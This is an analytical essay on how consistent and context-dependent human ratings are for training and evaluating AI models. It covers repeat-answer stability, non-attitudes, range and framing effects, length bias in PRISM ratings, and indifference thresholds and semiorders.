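Direct evidence on perceptual tasks is limited. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues excluded every viewer who changed an answer on a repeated pair of image edits, so their data can't show how often people normally give the same answer twice.

Qiu and colleagues had raters score the similarity of pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 5, then showed them some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. In 24 repeats for each question, raters gave the same score 18 times for form, 19 for meaning and 16 for overall similarity, and they never changed a score by more than one point. By contrast, different raters' scores differed by more than one point about a fifth of the time.

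Raters agreed with each other much less about meaning than about form, but they repeated their own scores as consistently for meaning as for form. This suggests that much of the disagreement about meaning came from steady differences in how people interpreted the question. The test was small and covered only text, so it is weak evidence of how consistently people repeat their judgements of image or speech quality.

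Preferences between chatbot replies appear less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was lower for slight preferences.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which describes a collection of rated chatbot conversations, identifies 42 people who each happened to receive identical replies. On a scale from 1 to 100, a person's scores for identical replies differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. When different people rated the same reply, their scores differed by 35.4 points on average. The identical replies usually came from two related models answering the same message, so the small gap shows that people can position a slider consistently, but not that they would give the same score a week later.

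### Moral choices over two weeks

Better data exist on whether people repeat their moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, with the patients' left-right positions and the order of their features changed.

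The researchers defined a person's stability on a pair of patients as the share of times they chose the patient they picked more often. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, stability was at least 99% for the three pairs on which almost everyone agreed and 86–88% for the three on which people disagreed. Only five participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

A rater's stability is higher than the rate at which two of their answers match. A rater with 90% stability gives the same answer on two occasions $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time.

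On one contested pair, 52.9% of choices went to one patient, so two people would disagree about half the time. Average stability was 86.4%. Allowing for its spread across participants, the same person would give different answers on two occasions roughly 20% of the time. Subtracting that 20% from the 50% leaves 30 percentage points, so about 60% of the disagreement lasted for the two weeks, and the rest came from people changing their own answers. For the other two contested pairs, the lasting share is a little over half.

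Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. On this pair, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the others. Misclicks probably explain little, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Complexity alone is not a good explanation either, because one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on as many features as the contested ones, yet answers to it were 99% stable.

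How close the two patients' scores were was a better predictor of whether answers stayed stable. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the contested pairs, participants' answers were more stable when their own weights put the patients further apart, with a correlation of 0.54.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on difficult pairs. These rates may be lower than the general population's, because the 404 who kept coming back, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks, may have been unusually careful.

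The pattern extends beyond judgements about kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants changed their verdict on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

Moral judgements can be extremely stable when the choice is clear. Low repeatability is a sign of a close or difficult choice, so a developer can't use it to tell evaluative judgements from perceptual ones.

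A model trained on someone's choices can also change more than the person does. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 82.7% of the time, and models of different people agreed 77.7%. But when they generated answers from a fixed rule, models trained on different sessions agreed only 89.3% of the time. More than half of the apparent change within a person could therefore come from training on only 60 choices at a time.

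### Answering without a settled view

Some raters change their answers because they hold no view on the question. An answer given without a view is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months or years earlier. Many seemed to be answering almost at random. People may give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

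Repeating items after different delays can help distinguish non-attitudes from changes of mind. Suppose 60% of raters have firm views and 40% guess between two options. Repeated answers will match $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ of the time, whether the delay is a day or a month. If people are gradually changing their minds, the match rate will fall as the delay grows. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that gradual change explains only a small part of the instability, though two weeks is a short time for moral views to change.

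Another possibility, described by the psychologist Paul Slovic in 1995, is that people often have no complete ranking of the options in mind. They instead form a "constructed preference" while answering, based on whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in which people chose one option over another but gave the other a higher numerical score, evidently because choosing and scoring brought different considerations to mind.

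A rater who constructs a preference only when asked can still give the same answer twice, because repeating a question in the same wording tends to bring the same considerations to mind. High repeatability therefore does not show that the rater would give the same answer if the question were worded differently.

Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. Someone with a non-attitude has no preference, so the variation in their answers can't reveal one.

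### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that developers have put great effort into combining raters' answers and very little into checking whether the answers express preferences at all. To show that this matters, they looked for inconsistencies in PRISM and in a dataset about harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

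Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 | 240 |
| Share inconsistent | 19.9% | 35.7% |

Neither percentage is a test–retest error rate. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies. An appendix counts pairs more broadly and gives a rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. That count probably includes different replies to the same message, which people are supposed to score differently.

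Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice. The 673 candidates come from only seven pairs of similar requests, and the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In about 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, but the 35.7% apparently includes these cases. A stricter count in the same paper classes 11.6% of the pairs as strongly inconsistent. That figure covers large gaps between requests with the same meaning and large gaps in the wrong direction.

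For a closer look at PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were all identical. They then classified each one:

| Classification | Cases | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | The content gives no plausible basis for a preference |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | There are several reasonable ways to judge the reply |
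| Measurement artefact | 4 (9.1%) | The rater seems confused or inattentive |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | The topic involves values and both scores are moderate |

One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100, and the researchers classed this as a non-attitude. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

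The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for large differences. The classification also depends on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this mostly follows from how they defined the category. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look the same.

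Some of the repeats may not have happened on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model, and these could be identical. Several of the published examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", which people are unlikely to have typed twice. If the two replies were on the same screen, different scores would be evidence of confusion or carelessness rather than a change of view over time.

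Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They measured how much each person's scores varied across requests on the same theme, relative to random sets of that person's scores. They then split raters at the median, repeatedly drew five raters per request, and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

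This measure can penalise careful raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests that range from harmless to very harmful, so a rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests on the same theme will give varied scores and may seem inconsistent. Someone who reacts only to the theme will seem consistent. This could help explain why the raters classed as more consistent gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. The paper describes that gap as the effect of filtering, but it is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

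The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the appendix. Using only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 (18.7%), so the published figure may combine them.

The paper gives good reasons to include repeated items in preference datasets, but its figures are not reliable estimates of how many answers in existing datasets are non-attitudes.

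### Noise models and averaging

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that richer statistical models can already handle inconsistency. For example, a Bradley–Terry model can give each rater a separate reliability, and other models can treat some items as noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that a noise model treats all inconsistency as the same, even though a constructed preference contains some information about values and a non-attitude contains none.

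A more basic difficulty is that a noise model still needs suitable data. If each rater answers an item only once, the model can distinguish a group whose members waver from one whose members consistently disagree only by using their answers to other items and assuming how the items are related. Repeating an item shows directly whether raters change their answers, so repeats are just as useful to a developer who prefers a noise model.

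Errors average out over many raters only if the errors don't favour one option. Suppose 70% of raters have a view, and 60% of those prefer reply A to reply B. If the other 30% guess at random, A wins with $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 57\%$ of the votes. But if those without a view pick the longer reply 80% of the time, and B is longer, A loses with $0.42 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 48\%$. Recruiting more raters would then make the wrong result more certain. The raters without a view would still repeat 68% of their answers, so a moderate repeat rate doesn't rule out this problem.

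Inattention could also explain many of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but a rater can pass an obvious check and still skim a later item. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

How training should handle changed answers depends on why they changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest using training methods that tolerate noise when the changes are random, and giving more weight to recent answers when people have changed their minds. Many of their participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better target, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which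 explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

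## Testing whether context changes the answer

A rater may give the same answer twice only because nothing around the question has changed. To test whether the answer depends on context, a developer has to keep the two options fixed and change something else, such as the other items in the session, the wording of the question or the way raters record their answers. Perceptual judgements also depend on context, and psychologists can predict some of the effects.

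### The other items in the session

In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people who rate items on a scale compromise between two habits. One is to spread the scale evenly from the worst item to the best. The other is to use every point on the scale about equally often. Let $R$ be an item's position within the range and $F$ its position in the rank order, both running from 0 to 1. The judgement is then

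$$J = wR + (1-w)F$$

where experiments usually put the weight $w$ near 0.5.

Suppose a recording has a quality of 40 on some physical measure, and listeners hear it with five others. With $w = 0.5$, the theory predicts these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Qualities in the session | $R$ | $F$ | $J$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, **40**, 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0, **40**, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
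| **40**, 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The recording is the same each time, but its rating falls from above the middle of the scale to the bottom. The order of the recordings within a session doesn't change, because $R$ and $F$ both rise with quality. A model trained on comparisons within each session would therefore be unaffected, but a model trained on the pooled ratings would have three different targets for the same recording.

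Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this effect with real listeners. They started from an earlier test in which 304 people rated speech from 187 sources, mostly synthesis systems, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). They then ran four new tests with 200 other listeners, using only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 sources respectively.

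In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, although five of the 11 were natural human speech. One synthesis system came last in the two smallest tests, averaging 0.89 points below its original score in the test with 23 sources and 1.28 points below in the test with 11. But listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

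The new tests recruited only native English speakers, which could account for some of the drop from the original scores. This change in listeners can't easily explain why the same system lost a further 0.39 points between two tests that recruited listeners in the same way.

The ranking of the top 11 also changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.83 in the broadest new test and only 0.31 in the narrowest. But only two of the 55 possible pairs had differed significantly in the original test, and both kept their order. In the narrowest test, 25 pairs differed significantly. Hearing only good systems apparently helped listeners tell them apart, so developers comparing strong systems should test them together, without weaker ones.

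Absolute scores from separate tests are much less useful. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises researchers to include competing systems in their own listening test instead of citing published scores. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the published score of one system, Tacotron 2, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but stronger competing systems may be part of the reason.

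A common remedy is to put the same "anchors", samples of known quality, in every session, but anchors can introduce effects of their own. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group of listeners rated identical filtered sounds lower when they appeared as anchors, probably because the training had explicitly mentioned anchors. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) concluded that a very good anchor unfairly lowers the ratings of other speech systems, while a very poor one seems to have no effect.

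### Similar in what respect

Using the same neighbours makes ratings easier to compare, but it doesn't specify which qualities raters should consider. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "similar" means very little until someone says in what respect. At an airport, a spectator might group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by owner, and all three groupings would be correct.

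Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave this flexibility a formal treatment, in which similarity depends on the features that two things share and the features that only one of them has. Context can change how much each feature counts. In one experiment, people chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, report the results, from which the share for the third country follows:

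| Third country | Sweden | Hungary | Third country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky argued that Poland made people think of political systems, which Austria shared with Sweden, while Norway made them think of geography, which favoured Hungary. But Norway may simply have taken votes from Sweden. The combined share for the Scandinavian countries fell only from 49% to 40%, so vote-splitting could account for most of Sweden's 35-point loss.

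Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, separated the two explanations by asking people to rank all three options after choosing one. Norway can take first place from Sweden without changing whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. Their preregistered replications used Tversky's countries and a similar task with drawings of faces. Choices shifted by 4.75% on average, but the rankings gave no indication of any remaining effect. *Features of similarity*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the remaining effect as 0.41%. A developer who asks raters to pick one of three items should therefore expect the third item to affect how many votes the other two get, even if nobody's view of those two has changed.

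Medin and colleagues have better evidence that a comparison can change what people see. They showed 24 students ambiguous drawings, such as a shape that could be seen as having three or four prongs, each next to a drawing that clearly had three or one that clearly had four. The students listed what the two drawings had in common and how they differed. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted the drawing shown beside it, and 4.86 fitted the alternative that wasn't shown. When the drawings were unambiguous, students more often mentioned features that set the two apart.

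Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which things are similar, but they disagree that this makes similarity useless. They argue that these respects vary in orderly ways and that comparing two things helps to select them. They also defend overall similarity, because two things that are alike in many ways support more predictions about each other than two things that match in only one. This is a good reason to ask about overall similarity as well as single aspects.

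### A million judgements by named aspect

Wang and colleagues, who made the TPIPS metric (a different group from the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference), asked both kinds of question. They used a language model to write three variations of a scene and an image generator to draw them. The variations were meant to make different images stand out in different ways, such as unusual lighting in one and an unusual camera angle in another. AI models then proposed about ten aspects to compare for each set.

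Five people judged each of the 24,342 sets. They dragged the name of each aspect onto the image that differed most in that respect, or into a "can't tell" bin. They also picked the image that looked most different overall. Hidden checks contained two copies of the same image, so the third was obviously the odd one out. The researchers dropped an aspect from the test set if at least three people put it in the "can't tell" bin. They ended up with just over a million votes.

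The human consensus was 67.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As with the ceiling for LPIPS, the formula sometimes compares a vote with itself, which raises the figure. The test set has about 4.7 votes per question, so agreement between different people was probably nearer 59%. That gives a kappa of about 0.39 if votes divide evenly among the images, close to the corrected 0.35 for image patches.

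Each score below is the percentage of human votes that match the metric's choice. The right-hand column covers the whole test set. About nine in ten questions in that set name an aspect.

| Metric | Overall question only | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 53.9 | 46.2 |
| DreamSim | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL embedding model, before training | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| TPIPS, trained from that model | 66.5 | 64.1 |

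DreamSim nearly matches TPIPS on the overall question but falls far behind on the whole test set, because it gives the same pair of images the same distance whatever the question. People's answers evidently depended on the aspect they were asked about. It is less clear that naming an aspect made people agree more, because Wang and colleagues don't report human consensus separately for the overall question, and TPIPS matched slightly more of the votes on that question than on the test set as a whole. Dropping the aspects that most people couldn't judge also raised the consensus figure.

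Training on named aspects helped. A version of TPIPS that processes both images together reached 64.7%, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best untrained model scoring images in pairs. This reduced the gap to the human consensus from 9.1 points to 2.8. With a fifth of the training data, the version in the table still reached 62.8%.

The LPIPS method of freezing the network and learning only channel weights did badly here, scoring 45.6%. Adapting the network as well raised the score to 63.8%, or to only 59.8% when every aspect shared the same channel weights. A small adjustment may therefore be enough for one kind of similarity but not for many.

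TPIPS also improved on images from 17 editing and graphics methods absent from its training data, but it remained 10 points short of the human consensus. It also doesn't fully isolate the requested aspect. When prompted to compare only the number of objects, it scored two ducks as more similar to another two ducks than to two objects of a different kind.

### Order, wording and response format

Evaluative answers can reverse when only the description of the options changes. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain, and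 under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme.

The order of cases also affects people's judgements, including those of people who study ethics professionally. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied which dilemma came first. In one pair, a runaway trolley was about to kill five people. One dilemma involved saving them by diverting the trolley towards one person, and the other by pushing someone into its path. Participants who judged the push first were more likely to rate the two acts the same.

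The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order even influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, but neither this nor expertise in the subject reduced the effects. Hiring experienced judges, as Hume would advise, may therefore not protect a dataset from order effects.

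These dilemmas are famous because they pull people in two directions, so they probably overstate the effect on routine judgements. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people hardly ever changed their choices on the uncontroversial pairs, even when the patients swapped places.

The way raters record an answer can also reverse a preference. In a 1971 experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered students pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning \$4 and a 1% chance of losing \$1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning \$16 and a 67% chance of losing \$2. Students often chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. Of 173 students, 73% did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. People seem to focus on the amount of money when they name a price and on the chance of winning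 when they choose.

A developer who plans to turn ratings of single replies into preferences should first have some raters both rate replies individually and compare them in pairs, then count how often they prefer the reply they rated lower.

### Length, style and what people say they value

Raters can also respond to features they weren't asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people in the PRISM dataset said they valued with what they rewarded. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2.

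The participants then rated 29,347 opening replies from 21 models. Up to four models answered each message, so the researchers could compare replies to the same message from the same person. They measured 12 features of each reply and estimated how the rating changed when one feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. They also accounted for which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen.

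| Feature | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |

The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusals. Together with positive tone and praise for the user, these features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven measures designed to match the survey. Ratings in a typical conversation spanned 52 points, so length made only a modest difference to any single rating, but a reward model can learn a small preference that recurs across thousands of comparisons.

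The preference for length depended on context. It was stronger for longer messages and in conversations about controversial topics. Later in a conversation, when both replies came from the same model, it shrank to 1.84 points.

This is not necessarily all bias. Longer replies may contain more useful information, and Chen and colleagues had no independent check of accuracy. In written feedback, they detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from only 7%. The replies also came from late-2023 models and were capped in length, with a median of 57 words, so the result may not hold for the long answers that newer models can give.

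Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who gave a quality more importance rewarded it more. They did not find this when they measured the qualities from the text. Giving a quality one standard deviation more importance raised the reward for the matching feature by only 0.09 points on average, with a standard error of 0.08. But the text measures were crude. The factuality measure, for instance, counted numbers and capitalised words, and it barely correlated with how factual people thought a reply was.

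The link rose to 0.93 points, on average across the qualities, when the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model. People who valued creativity, for example, could now show it by giving higher ratings to models that others found creative. The gap between stated and rewarded priorities was therefore partly a measurement problem and doesn't show that people are wrong about what they value.

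People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, but people's stated relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded it. Adding those priorities to a model that already ordered 65.8% of reply pairs correctly didn't detectably improve it. A developer who needs to know how long answers should be will probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

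### How far naming the criterion helps

A developer can often settle a perceptual question by specifying it more fully. For example, they can ask "Which image has more similar lighting?" instead of "Which image is more similar?" and have raters use the same screen in the same room. According to *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, differences in volume affect how natural a voice sounds, so a developer can adjust the recordings to the same volume. The developer can base these choices on how people will use the product.

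Naming a criterion helps less when raters must infer it from other features. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer replies as more factual and replies with lists as more helpful. Raters asked "Which reply is more factual?" may therefore still be influenced by length. A rater with time and sources can check the facts, but has no similar way to check how much weight accuracy should get relative to clarity or tone.

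Qiu and colleagues' comparisons of chatbot replies fit this pattern. Raters agreed more about similarity in form, which they could see on the page, than about overall similarity, but asking them to judge similarity in meaning did not improve agreement.

A brief definition of harm may achieve very little, as in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Keeping the wording constant doesn't settle an evaluative question either. A developer could describe every medical choice in terms of lives saved and get more consistent answers, but that wording favours one option, and there is no standard condition, like normal daylight for judging colour, to show that it is the right one.

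### Changing one feature at a time

To test a dataset for these effects, take a few hundred typical pairs and create a second version of the task that differs in a single feature:

| Feature | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Reply A on the left | Reply A on the right |
| Neighbours | Pairs of mixed quality | Mostly strong replies |
| Previous case | A mild request first | A serious request first |
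| Wording | Outcomes as lives saved | The same outcomes as deaths |
| Criterion | "Which is better?" | "Which is more accurate?" |
| Response format | Choose one | Rate each separately |
| Length | The full reply | A shorter reply with the same claims |
| Medium | Text | Speech |

A test of context should assign raters to versions at random and give the original version to two separate groups. The second group is needed as a baseline, because winners change by chance even when the context doesn't. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A. A panel of nine will pick A about 73% of the time, so two such panels will pick the same winner about 61% of the time. If a new wording changes 45% of winners and repeating the original changes 39%, the new wording accounts for about 6 percentage points. The 53% match between text and audio winners needs the same kind of baseline.

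Measuring the average shift in votes also helps. With 200 pairs and ten answers per pair in each version, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points if the answers are independent, and wider if each rater answers many questions. The average will show a general preference for the left-hand reply or the longer one. But changes that help some replies and hurt others can cancel out in the average, so the developer should also look at individual pairs.

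A smaller project can show the same raters both versions, with a delay between them, and repeat some items unchanged. If raters give the same answer 87% of the time when an item is unchanged and 75% of the time when its wording changes, the 12-point difference is the effect of the wording beyond their ordinary inconsistency.

A developer's response to a context effect should depend on whether that feature of the context ought to matter. A reply's position and the other replies shown beside it have no bearing on which reply is better, so a developer can vary them at random and average the answers. The criterion and the medium are part of the question, so the training data should record them and the model should receive them as input, as TPIPS receives the name of the aspect. If a shorter reply loses to a longer one that makes the same claims, then before correcting for length, the developer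 needs to ask users whether they want the extra words.

Averaging is a poor way to handle a framing effect like the one in the disease problem. The average of 72% and 22% is 47%, which looks like an almost even split, although large majorities favoured opposite options under the two wordings. A developer should keep the two results separate and not train on either as the public's preference without an independent reason to prefer that wording.

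## Recording near-ties and finding the indifference threshold

Raters are least consistent when two options are nearly equal. A developer can let them report a tie, but a tie can mean several things, and raters differ in how close two options must be before they report one. A rater's indifference threshold is the gap in score below which they report no preference. The idea comes from research on perception, where an experimenter can measure a threshold in physical units such as grams.

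### Thresholds in perception

The nineteenth-century German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare lifted weights and found that the just noticeable difference grows with the starting weight. Weber's law is

$$\Delta I = kI$$

where $I$ is the starting intensity, $\Delta I$ is the just noticeable difference and $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 0.02, a person notices 2 extra grams on a 100-gram weight but needs 20 extra grams on a one-kilogram weight. The law fails near the upper and lower limits of what people can perceive.

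People don't suddenly start to notice a difference at the threshold. A curve called the psychometric function relates the size of a physical difference to how often people detect it. Experimenters who use a forced choice often put the threshold at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With a threshold of 2 grams, the simplest case of Thurstone's law gives these results:

| Extra weight | Correct answers |
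|---|---|
| 0 g | 50% |
| 0.5 g | 57% |
| 1 g | 63% |
| 2 g | 75% |
| 4 g | 91% |
| 6 g | 98% |

A person comparing weights 1 gram apart might well say they feel the same, yet would pick the heavier one 63% of the time if forced to choose. Forced choices therefore capture differences that people would report as ties. The threshold is conventionally the difference at which people choose correctly 75% of the time. A 90% criterion would give a larger threshold from the same data.

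Whether people report a tie also depends on how sure they need to be before naming a winner, so two people with the same just noticeable difference can have different indifference thresholds.

### Why ties don't add up

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) dropped this assumption because people can't perfectly discriminate between options.

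Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a series of 401 cups, the first has one cube's worth of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between one cup and the next, so they are indifferent between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

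Luce called this kind of preference pattern a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when there are scores $u$ and a fixed threshold $\delta$ such that

$$x \text{ is preferred to } y \iff u(x) > u(y) + \delta$$

With scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and a threshold of 1, neighbouring options tie, but the third option beats the first.

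Weber's law fits this form if the score is the logarithm of intensity, because a constant ratio then becomes a constant difference, $\delta = \log(1+k)$. If people needed 10% more sugar to taste a change, Luce's row of coffees would span about 17 just noticeable steps, since $\ln 5 / \ln 1.1 \approx 16.9$.

A developer should therefore not give every reply in a chain of ties the same score, because the replies at the two ends may differ a lot. Small changes to a model can add up in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes Warren Quinn's example of a "self-torturer", who receives \$10,000 each time he turns up a pain device by a negligible amount. He can never turn it down again, and may end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to zero. A company that releases each update because raters call it a tie with the previous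 version could end up with a clearly worse model, so it should also compare new versions with a much older one.

### What a tie can mean

Raters may report a tie when they can easily tell the options apart. The table gives four things they might mean.

| Meaning | Example with chatbot replies | Can it happen in a perceptual task? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell them apart." | The replies differ by one synonym. | Yes, often |
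| "I see a difference but don't care." | One reply uses bullet points and the other uses numbers. | Only in a modified form, when visible differences seem equally large |
| "Each is better in its own way." | One reply is practical and the other is comforting. | Yes, for overall similarity |
| "I have no view." | Both replies are about a subject the rater doesn't understand. | Rarely |

Of these, only a failure to notice the distortion matters in a same-or-different test. Judgements of overall similarity are more complicated. A viewer may see that one copy of a photograph is blurred and the other is noisy, and judge them equally close to the original. Someone comparing coloured shapes may be unable to weigh colour against shape. Asking about a single aspect, such as colour, removes that problem. Viewers rarely have no opinion at all, because they only have to look, though they may not understand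 the question.

More information may or may not help a rater who has no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that can be completed in only one way, in several ways or not at all. A rater who can't choose between two programs might have a clear preference after running them. Another rater might settle on either of two replies depending on what they thought about first, so the resulting preference would be constructed. Some people may never be able to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

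### The small-improvement test

A rater who thinks two replies are exactly equal should prefer either one after even a slight improvement. Philosophers use this idea to argue that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

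Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the Small-Improvement Argument. It has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then also be better than B.

To try this with chatbot replies, suppose a user has just missed out on a promotion. Reply A is a practical plan for the next six months, and reply B is a kind message that helps the user think about whether they wanted the job. A rater calls them a tie. The developer then adds a useful draft email to A. If the rater prefers the new version to the original but still can't choose between it and B, the rater probably didn't see A and B as exactly equal.

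A threshold could still explain this result. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the third option is noticeably better than the first, but both tie with the middle one. The developer should therefore create A++ by adding a second improvement that the rater also notices and values. If the rater prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A, then A++ must score more than two thresholds above A, and B can't be within one threshold of both. If the rater still judges B to be tied with all three versions, no single scale with a fixed threshold fits their answers. This assumes they answer consistently, so the developer should repeat the comparisons before relying on the result.

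Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think the options are comparable but we don't know enough to rank them. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer. Chang proposes that comparable options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

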